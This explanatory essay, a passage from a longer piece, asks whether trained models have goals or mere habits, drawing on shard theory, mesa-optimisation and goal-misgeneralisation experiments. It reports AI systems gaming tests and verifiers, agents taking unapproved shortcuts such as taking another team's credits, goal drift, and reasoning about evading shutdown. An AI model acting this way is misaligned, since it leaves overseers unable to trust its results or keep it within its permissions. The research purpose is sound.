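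If the model wanted low loss, it would adjust when its rule stopped working. Suppose the text changes so that "the" makes up 10% of the words and the four nouns share the rest equally. The model still gives "the" a probability of 1/2, and its loss rises from 2 bits to 2.8, although a predictor with the new frequencies would reach about 2.3. The training program, not the model, measures the loss, and it would correct the model's probabilities if training resumed. "It wants low loss" is therefore a fair summary of the model and the training program together, but not of the model alone.

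The second description also doesn't specify which text the loss is measured on. When the cycle of nouns reverses, the predictor with two words of context fails on the new text but still perfectly predicts how the original text would have continued. Training never distinguished between these two objectives. Similarly, a large language model's objective could be to predict the next word of any text, of typical web text from a certain year, or of a random passage from its training set. Under the last objective, the model's performance on a prompt from outside the training set is undefined, so nobody could say that it had learned a proxy that fails there. Some researchers accept this and ask instead what kind of system the developers hoped to get, and why anyone should expect training to produce it rather than another system that does equally well on the same data.

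The third description is true and explains where the disposition came from, but predicting what the model will do with new text requires knowing the rule itself. The third description also doesn't always rule out the other two. Training shaped everything a network has learned, so if a capable model did have a goal, the third description would be true of that goal too. In the word-frequency model, the rule and its history explain all the behaviour without a goal.

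### Would "goal-like" be a better word?

The forum post *Not a Goal. A Goal-like behavior* proposes terms such as "goal-like behaviour" and "deception-like behaviour", so that people can discuss a model's outputs without implying a mind behind them. The suffix is meant to show where a pattern came from, because a model can display a pattern it did not originate. The post argues that safety work still has to deal with the effects, since they are nearly the same whether or not the goal is real.

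A reader asked when it would be right to drop the suffix "-like", comparing its use to saying that a bomb "exhibited explosion-like behavior" or that a computer exhibited calculation-like behavior. The author conceded that authorship was the wrong criterion, since a calculator did not invent arithmetic but does calculate. The revised rule was to drop the suffix once someone has shown that the system has the capacity the plain word implies. For deception, this would be the capacity to represent what is true and deliberately output something else. Another reader thought leading models already met this standard, because researchers have found internal patterns that accompany deception. The author disagreed and called the boundary intentionally fuzzy and hard to cross.

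Describing a heuristic as "goal-like" avoids the mistake of calling it a goal, but gives little idea of how a system will behave. The term is too generous for the word-frequency model, which produces the same output in all circumstances. For a system that plans, it leaves open whether the system would find another route to the same result if someone blocked the first, which has to be tested by experiment.

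### Does training for reward create a desire for reward?

The main argument against "it wants low loss" comes from reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward takes the place of the loss. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Turner argues that training for reward will not generally produce such systems.

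In the essay's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it". These computations are about rubbish, and training strengthened none about the button because none had contributed to the reward. When the AI later learns what the button does, it has no reason to press it.

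Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that seek it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. He also gives a more exact argument. Suppose an agent gets a reward if and only if it reaches a certain object, which is the only red thing around. Selecting for reward then equally selects for reaching that object and for reaching red things. As long as the three always go together, selection gives an agent that aims at the reward no advantage over one that aims at the object or at red things.

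Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour with the most reward, but they assume that the system explores its options thoroughly. A real system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A later note limits the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely a system is to take each action.

Turner says a similar lesson applies to loss. Quintin Pope, who works with him on a theory of how values form, made the same point about the language model GPT-4 in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said that its developers used predictive loss only to train it, and that minimising this loss is not the model's goal.

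Critics of the essay reply that in real training, doing the task well and getting reward do not always coincide. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a confident but false answer to one question in 20. A system that aims at the grader's approval collects a reward there that a system aiming at the truth misses, so selection favours the first. This is more likely to matter if the system already understands graders. The essay mentions language models that go from pretraining into reinforcement learning, but does not analyse them. Such models have processed a great deal of text about rewards and test scores before they receive their first reward, so they may already contain computations about reward that training can strengthen.

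Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees that trained systems are not reward-seekers by definition, but thinks that some form of reward-seeking is very likely. His example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gamed the tests meant to check its code. This may not show reward-seeking, because a model can learn tricks that pass tests without aiming at the reward signal itself.

Part of the dispute may be about whether the aim belongs to the training procedure or to the trained system. Turner describes an argument with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had presented reward maximisation as the expected result of reinforcement learning. A reader suggested that Bengio meant only that the training procedure searches for a system with high reward, which could itself have some other aim. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant the trained system, at least in his slides. The distinction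 is useful in either case, and Turner credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with pointing out that a system optimised by reward need not aim to maximise it.

### Systems that optimise for a proxy

A trained system might still optimise for something. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described how training could produce a system that contains an objective and searches for outputs or plans that score well on it. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser and the training procedure that produces it the base optimiser. The system's objective only has to correlate with the intended result during training, so it can be a proxy. For example, a robot trained to put rubbish in a bin might search for ways to get rubbish out of sight. If the bin was the only hiding place during training, its trainer would notice nothing wrong, but in a room with a rug the robot might put the rubbish under the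 rug.

The word-frequency model is not a mesa-optimiser, because it does not search for anything. It is harder to tell whether large models are, and good performance on a task is not enough to show that they are. Llama 3, for example, answers arithmetic problems largely by adding up the effects of many small rules, without any apparent search among possible answers.

A mesa-optimiser is a possible result of training, but the concept doesn't establish how often training would produce one. Requiring an internal search may also be too strict, since a large set of rules could steer toward the same result from many starting points without searching. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser avoids this problem because it depends on what a system reliably chooses. It can therefore apply to a system that neither represents reward nor searches for it.

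### Values made of heuristics

Shard theory, which Pope and Turner helped to develop, holds that values grow out of heuristics that particular situations activate. A child who reaches for a juice pouch and enjoys the juice becomes more likely to reach for one again. Over time, many such heuristics form a cluster, called a shard, which favours plans that end in juice whenever juice seems available. Other shards favour other plans, and the child does whatever they jointly support. On this view, heuristics and values differ partly in degree.

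In the AXRP interview, Pope divided human values into two parts. The first is which plans come to mind. For example, when people think about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they imagine firefighters rescuing her, not an explosion that throws her body clear. The second is the ability to compare plans and prefer one. A language model clearly has something like the first part, since it is more likely to produce some continuations than others.

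The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that many plans come to mind because they are easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. Pope replied that the main difference is that people endorse values, both their own and each other's. Someone who is better at Python than at JavaScript might happily take a pill that reversed this, but would not want to stop being a good person.

By this standard, the word-frequency rule is at most a habit, because the model can't compare two outputs or assess its own rule. A capable language model can do both in words, though Pope warned that ChatGPT's answers about how it thinks are often completely wrong. Endorsement also seems to be a better test of values than of goals. A smoker who wants to quit may still search hard for a cigarette, and finding one is the smoker's goal in the sense that matters for predicting the smoker's behavior.

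Shard theory is also imprecise. It has no rule for identifying a shard among a network's weights, or for deciding when several heuristics have become one value. Until it has such rules, it will be hard to find a network that would be evidence against the theory.

Other researchers expect a planner to take over from the heuristics eventually. Suppose someone camping in a forest feels alarmed by crunching sounds at night without knowing why. Once they work out that the alarm helps prevent ambushes, they can adopt avoiding ambushes as an aim and pursue it in new ways, such as watching the grass or moving the camp. The planner could then use this aim as a clue to a broader one, such as staying alive, and continue until it had merged most of its aims. A system that did this would cope better with unfamiliar situations, so training in varied conditions might favour such a system.

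Turner and others doubt that the process would go that far. The heuristics might control the planner, activating it when a plan would be useful, instead of serving as its raw material. Separate aims also don't have to merge into one quantity to maximise. A person who likes both diamonds and ice cream may be content with a certain amount of each.

A planner could also interpret the same heuristic in several ways. The word-frequency rule, "Give 'the' half the probability", might be a means of predicting well or a means of making half of all words "the", and both interpretations fit the training record. A planner that adopted the first aim would drop the rule as soon as the text's word frequencies changed, while one that adopted the second would, if it could, edit other people's text to make half the words "the". Knowing why training kept a rule is therefore not enough to predict which goal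 a planner would derive from it.

### What prediction rewards

A goal matters most when a system can choose how to reach it. An agent learning a long game may have to make thousands of moves before it gets any reward, so nearly everything it learns is a means to a later result. In pretraining, a predictor is scored on each prediction immediately, and the text that follows is the same whatever it predicted, so no prediction can make a later word easier to predict.

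If training instead scored the model on text it wrote itself, the model could bring its loss close to zero by writing "the the the …" with near certainty. Choosing predictable words would then be a means to low loss. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward this, which is why some researchers think it is misleading to describe pure predictors as agents with aims, even though one can always write down some quantity that a predictor maximises.

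This argument covers only steps outside the model. Within a single prediction, early layers compute things that are useful only to later layers, and a large enough network might carry out a long chain of means and ends this way. Reinforcement learning on long tasks also provides the external steps that pretraining lacks. A model that learns to repair a program over hundreds of actions has to learn many actions that are useful only for what they make possible later. In a later comment on his own essay, Turner wrote that he expected the most important systems to be language models with tools attached, and the models themselves to be tools rather than agents. Training on long tasks makes that less certain.

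A predictor with few external means can still need great ability. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a list in which each product of two primes is followed by the primes. Suppose an entry begins with 8,633. The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a predictor has to find the factors. If it knows only that the next number is a two-digit prime, guessing uniformly among the 21 candidates gives an expected loss of about 4.4 bits.

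Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who plays a person so accurately that she makes the same errors, though she is not as error-prone as her character. Similarly, a character's aims in a text are not necessarily those of the model that predicts the text, so the output alone is a poor guide to the model's own aims.

A reviewer objected that the essay's title claims more than its argument supports. The argument shows that the training task is prediction, but a system trained to predict could still be an imitator internally, much as a system trained on reward need not seek reward. Readers also disputed the claim that the task is harder than being a human, because people also face tasks at which they could always improve. Yudkowsky confirmed a narrower reading, in which prediction training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. This helps explain why a model learns more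 than word frequencies, but it doesn't settle what aims, if any, the more capable model acquires.

### Could an early proxy become a permanent goal?

Early heuristics would matter much more if a system's first goals were built from them and then stayed fixed. Turner makes a version of this argument, predicting that before a system could come to aim at reward, it would already aim at something that coincided with reward earlier in training. For example, an intelligent robot that aimed to put rubbish away would avoid its reward button, because it would foresee that if it learned to value the button, it would leave the rubbish where it was.

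A general version of the argument needs four premises:

1. A network learns simple proxies for the trained-for result before it has an accurate concept of that result.
2. At some point in training, the network comes to have goals.
3. This happens while its best concept of the trained-for result is still a proxy, and its goal is that proxy.
4. Later training improves the network's knowledge but leaves the goal as it was.

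The third premise is doubtful for language models. Pretraining teaches them a lot about instructions and ethics before developers train them to carry out tasks. If goals form only in the later phase, gradient descent can build on a fairly good concept of what the developers want. Defenders of the argument reply that developers do not train for exactly what they want. Human graders have biases and sometimes reward pleasing falsehoods, so a model that understands its situation well might learn to aim for high ratings. It is also unclear how accurate a concept has to be before it stops being a proxy.

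The fourth premise depends on how the network represents its goal. Suppose developers train a network to follow instructions within ethical limits, and its goal is its own imperfect concept of doing so. When a flaw in that concept leads to a mistake, the gradient corrects the concept and therefore the goal. For the old goal to survive, the network would need a second, more accurate concept alongside it, and the first small step toward building one would bring little benefit.

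If the goal is instead unrelated to what the trainers want, such as making paperclips, the model can learn more and more about what they want without its goal changing, and may behave well only because doing so serves that goal. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the early proxy and the later, more accurate concept are one representation or two. A defender might add that even a single concept could become fixed too early, if the network began to protect its goal before training had finished refining it.

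People may be a precedent for the fourth premise. Most come to care about friends and interests long before they hear of the brain's reward system, and learning about it does not usually make them live for reward. But people also change their values after reading a book or talking to a friend, which looks very unlike gradient descent, so the comparison is only weak evidence about networks.

The word-frequency stage is good evidence for a narrow form of the first premise, since every model family that Michaelov and colleagues compared matched simple statistics first. It doesn't support the second or third premise. At that stage, Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models were still producing phrases like "of the first of the same", which don't suggest a system that adjusts its means to reach a result. Anything that could pass for a goal would have to appear much later, when the model's concepts had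 changed from those of the frequency stage.

The frequency stage is evidence against the fourth premise. The models' predictions moved away from word frequencies once using context gave a lower loss, and finished models retain only a frequency component whose effect the rest of the network can override. Training corrects the reliance on word frequency so thoroughly because frequency is a poor guide at most positions in a text. It would correct a proxy goal far less if that goal differed from the intended one in only a few training examples.

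Two other results are more relevant to the argument. Some of Li and colleagues' networks kept an early parity shortcut, and in Chen and colleagues' BERT models, an early strategy could keep attention to grammar from emerging in the usual way. So early learning can influence which of several workable methods a network ends up using. But these are methods, and neither experiment tested whether the network would look for another way to get the same result if its method stopped working.

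## How can a habit be told apart from a goal by experiment?

An experimenter can tell a habit from a goal by changing the circumstances and observing what the system does. Under familiar conditions the two look alike, because training kept the habit for producing the same result that a system with a goal would aim for. The experimenter can alter the data so that the rule no longer works, remove the benefit of the behaviour, or block the usual way of achieving the result. The weights must stay frozen during the test, because otherwise any adjustment in behaviour might come from further training.

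| Test | A fixed habit | A proxy goal | The intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the data so the rule no longer pays | Continues unchanged | Still aims at the proxy | Adapts to the new data |
| Remove the benefit of the behaviour | Continues | Continues if the behaviour still yields the proxy | Stops |
| Block the usual means but leave another | Repeats the blocked action or stalls | Finds another way to the proxy | Finds another way to the intended result |

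Of the three tests, only the one that blocks the usual means clearly distinguishes a habit from a proxy goal. In the other two, either one can sustain a behaviour that no longer serves the intended result.

Animal researchers have long tested whether an action is a habit by removing its benefit. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which a rat learns an action that earns food and then becomes too full to want any. The experimenter measures whether the rat keeps taking the action while no food follows. The rat should stop if it acts for the food and continue if it acts from habit. Other experimenters put animals off the food with an unpleasant injection. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that extensively trained animals often keep taking the action even then. Practice can apparently turn a goal-directed action into a habit, which is the reverse of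 the development that shard theory describes.

### Testing the word-frequency predictor

Suppose the word-frequency predictor has learned the text "the A the B the C the D …". It gives "the" a probability of about 1/2, each noun about 1/8, and each of the three unused words 1/1,024. The experimenter freezes the weights and replaces every "the" with one of the unused words, X. A predictor using only word frequencies could still reach a loss of 2 bits per word on the new text. But the frozen predictor keeps giving "the" half the probability, so its loss rises from about 2 bits to about 6.5, more than twice the loss of uniform guessing, and it does nothing to lower that loss however long the text continues.

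Removing the benefit of a heuristic does not change the predictor's output, because the benefit is a lower loss, which only the training program measures.

Blocking the means to a supposed goal can mislead an observer. If the experimenter bans the word "the" from the output, softmax divides its probability among the other words, and each noun's probability rises from about 1/8 to about 1/4. Softmax would do this to any predictor, whether or not the new probabilities suited the text, so the rise doesn't show that the predictor has found another route.

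A large language model would probably start predicting X after a few repetitions, through in-context learning. But a learned rule such as "expect whatever has been common recently" could also produce this adjustment, so passing one test is not enough to show that the model has a goal.

### The coin that moved

The best-known experiment of this kind used a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to cross a level from left to right, past enemies and obstacles, and collect a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. During training, which used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places.

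The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward favored neither. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so its success rate needs a baseline. In a replication using *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting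 their own algorithm, but these figures concern the standard agent.

To find out what the agent was aiming at, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If the wall had been its goal, it should have stopped there or come back. The result suggests that the agent was following a rule, "keep going right", rather than trying to reach a particular place. Its behavior was still more flexible than a fixed sequence of movements, because every level required different jumps and dodges.

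The agent also had a critic, a second part that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on those values. Someone who had examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall. A single system can therefore contain two conflicting proxies, so there may be no single answer to what its goal is.

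### Competent pursuit and plain failure

Langosco and colleagues call the coin result goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from cases where an agent can no longer do anything sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. In the new situation, the system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform well. Without that tuning, its behaviour must be consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

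"Consistent" means only that an observer can view the behaviour as doing the other task well. Shah and colleagues do not require the system to represent or desire the goal, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. A loose reading of this definition would give even the frozen word-frequency predictor the goal of matching the old frequencies. In their own examples, they avoid such cases by requiring a non-trivial task that the system performs nearly as well as possible.

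One of their examples shows why competence matters. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the team turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner and kept collecting negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. Standing still would usually have earned it 0 or 1.

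The two kinds of failure may also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of the world and has a separate way of scoring outcomes. Improving that model should reduce plain failure. But if the scoring is biased, the same improvement makes the system better at reaching the wrong outcome.

### When the behaviour stops being useful

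Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. The agent had learned to collect keys as a means to a reward, and it kept collecting them after extra keys stopped helping. We would expect this whether collecting keys was a habit or a proxy goal.

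In a similar game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it got fewer apples. It collected more shields than an agent trained on long episodes, but fewer than one that always preferred shields would have. A behavior can therefore depend only partly on its benefit.

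Language models can learn comparable shortcuts when their reward comes from automatic checks of their answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) described trains to models and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. A checker that tests only whether each train gets the right label accepts the list. The team therefore renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A general rule still works with the new names, but a list of the old names does not.

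GPT-5-nano used this shortcut on 368 of 1,000 tasks and GPT-5 on four. Models that probably had not received this kind of training never used it. Developers do not disclose all their training methods, so a controlled experiment is better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight model, changing only the checker. With the lenient checker, the reward for correct labels and the reward for rules that survive renaming diverged around step 250, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. However, a shortcut in a finished model may have begun before reinforcement learning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can also amplify shortcuts from earlier fine-tuning.

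GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, mostly on difficult tasks. A system with the goal of passing the check might look for the rule first and list names if it found none, but a system with the habit "if no rule turns up, list the names" might do the same. The renaming can't distinguish the two because it happens after the model has answered. An experimenter could instead tell the model in advance that the names will change. A system with the goal should then stop listing names, while a system with the fixed habit should continue.

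### Goals given in a prompt

Language-model agents, models with tools for acting on a computer, usually get their goal in words. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), an agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to minimise carbon emissions. In some runs it first had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 rounds, as a temporary means to that goal, and then return to cutting emissions. Profitable stocks and low-emission stocks were separate groups, so its trades showed which goal it was following.

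The team measured drift by comparing each test run with an undisturbed one. If the share of the budget invested in line with the goal fell from 80% to 60%, for example, the drift score was 0.2. They also scored how far agents failed to sell the old, profitable stocks. Drift tended to grow with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but its score for failing to sell reached 0.72 in the hardest condition.

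Three control experiments looked for the cause:

- The team replaced the temporary phase with an equally long run of a single repeated token. Most drift scores fell substantially, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause.
- They replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, as if the agent were continuing the pattern.
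- They deleted the conversation but left the portfolio unchanged. Drift no longer tended to rise with the length of the phase.

Arike and colleagues conclude that pattern-matching is the main mechanism, but they call the evidence from the meaningless strings only suggestive, because most of the correlations with ordinary drift were not statistically significant. Deleting the conversation is the more convincing control, since it removed the record of past behaviour and left the task in place. If they are right about the mechanism, the agents had picked up something like a habit within a single conversation.

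Newer models resist drift better, but not under all conditions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same trading simulation and found that every model tested except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds despite messages urging it to change course. When the newer models took over a conversation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests.

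Menon and colleagues also rewrote the goal in the instructions after 15 rounds, without announcing the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old goal when it answered directly, but usually switched to the new one when it reasoned first. The same model can therefore behave more like a system with a habit or more like one with a goal, depending on whether it reasons before answering.

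### Blocked routes and useless shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the experiment closest to the table's last two rows. It gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team was running out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent could either reduce its use and ask for more, or take credits from another team without approval. Each model ran eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

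Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The rates below come from 210 runs per version.

| Change to the task | Rate before | Rate after | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | 1.9% | 17.6% | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | 1.9% | 8.1% | +6.2 |
| Make the permitted shortcut useless | 8.1% | 0.5% | −7.6 |
| Make the rules vague | 1.9% | 6.7% | +4.8 |
| Describe success as critical | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.0 |

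Agents used the permitted shortcut much less when it no longer helped. If using it were a fixed habit, they would have kept using it about as often. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. In 74 of the 83 clear cases reviewed across all versions, agents had tried the official procedure first. The agents seem to adjust their methods to complete a task.

Most agents did not take the shortcut even when the official procedure was blocked, but they may still have had a goal. An agent that aims to finish the task within the rules should stop when no permitted route is left. In the credits task, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team. To tell a rule-abiding goal apart from a habit, the experiment would need a second permitted route that the agent had to find for itself.

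The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that they recorded behaviour, not underlying goals, and that the effect of blocking the procedure depends on how hard the block was to bypass in these tasks. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

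### Habits that imitate goals

No finite set of behavioral tests can prove that a system has a goal, because a large enough set of habits would pass them all. Suppose an agent walks to a target on an open grid of 20 by 20 squares. A table with one move for each of the 400 squares would take it to a fixed target from anywhere. If the target can move too, the table needs a move for every combination of positions, or 160,000 entries. This larger table would pass any test that moved the agent or the target, but fail if someone added a wall that blocked the agent's route.

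Each new kind of change multiplies the size of the table, while a method that searches for a route can stay about as short as before. Tests are therefore most informative when the possible situations far outnumber the rules a system could hold, and when the experimenter chooses the test situations after training. Whether the 160,000-entry table has a goal depends partly on the definition. It could have one under a purely behavioural standard like Shah and colleagues', but not under a standard that requires search.

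Langosco and colleagues tried to measure the distinction by comparing how well two kinds of explanation predicted a path through a grid. One was an "agent" that pursues some target, and the other was a "device" that picks its moves from a fixed table. Paths that led reliably to the wrong target had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 0.07 for paths that imitated a system with one memorised route. But the devices could detect only the kind of square in front of them. A device that could also detect its position could have reproduced the paths to the fixed wrong target, so the result depends partly on which habits the experimenter allows.

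Failing a test is also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) discusses two reasons why someone might continue an action after its outcome has become worthless. The link from cue to action may be too strong, or the person may have only weakly learned which action produces which outcome, which is a gap in knowledge rather than an excess of habit.

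A system that stops when the outcome loses its value may still not be planning. According to *Predictive representations*, a stored summary of which situations usually follow an action would produce the same result, because the new value applies to the summary immediately. Changing where the action leads would reveal the difference, because the summary would then be out of date. Both of the 2026 works propose supplementing behavioural tests by decoding information about goals from a network's activations or by intervening in its internal workings. Decoding alone is inconclusive, because a network may contain information about a goal without using it to choose its actions.

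### What do these agents show about pure predictors?

Experiments on agents are weak evidence about systems that have learned only to predict text. CoinRun rewarded agents for long chains of moves toward a later result, and ordinary pretraining has no such reward.

The language-model agents had further training after pretraining, and their goal came from the prompt. If a text describes a fund manager who must cut emissions, buying low-emission stocks is a probable continuation, and a predictor with no aims of its own could produce it. If the conversation then fills with purchases made for profit, more such purchases become probable. Prediction alone could explain both why the agents pursued the goal and why they drifted from it.

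An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closer to a pure predictor. They used no reinforcement learning and simply gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten sample dialogues. In each, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When the new problem was "6 + 2", with no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" Once the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8, so its only failure was the needless question. Shah and colleagues describe the model's goal as asking at least one question before answering. But the question was arguably a success at the model's pretraining task, because after ten dialogues that all began with a question, another question is a reasonable prediction of how the text continues.

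Later training can also change the behaviour a great deal. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one 7-billion-weight model at 16 points after pretraining, using 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown. The share of answers with reasoning of this kind was 25.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, and 11.8% at the end. The 46.1% figure is uncertain because two automatic judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that step. Even so, a finished agent's behaviour is a poor guide to its behaviour at earlier stages, and none of the 16 versions was still a pure predictor.

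An experimenter could test directly whether a model with only pretraining ever chooses words to make its later predictions easier. Suppose that in an artificial training text, P and Q follow the marker M equally often. After P come ten tokens in a fixed order, and after Q come ten tokens drawn at random from a set of eight. A model that has learned the text has a total loss of 0 bits on the ten tokens after P and 30 bits on those after Q. The experimenter then samples the model's continuations of M at a temperature of 1. A pure predictor should write P about half the time, but a system that aimed at low loss on its own later words should write it more often. Training a second model with P and Q swapped would show whether any excess was just a preference for one of the two tokens.
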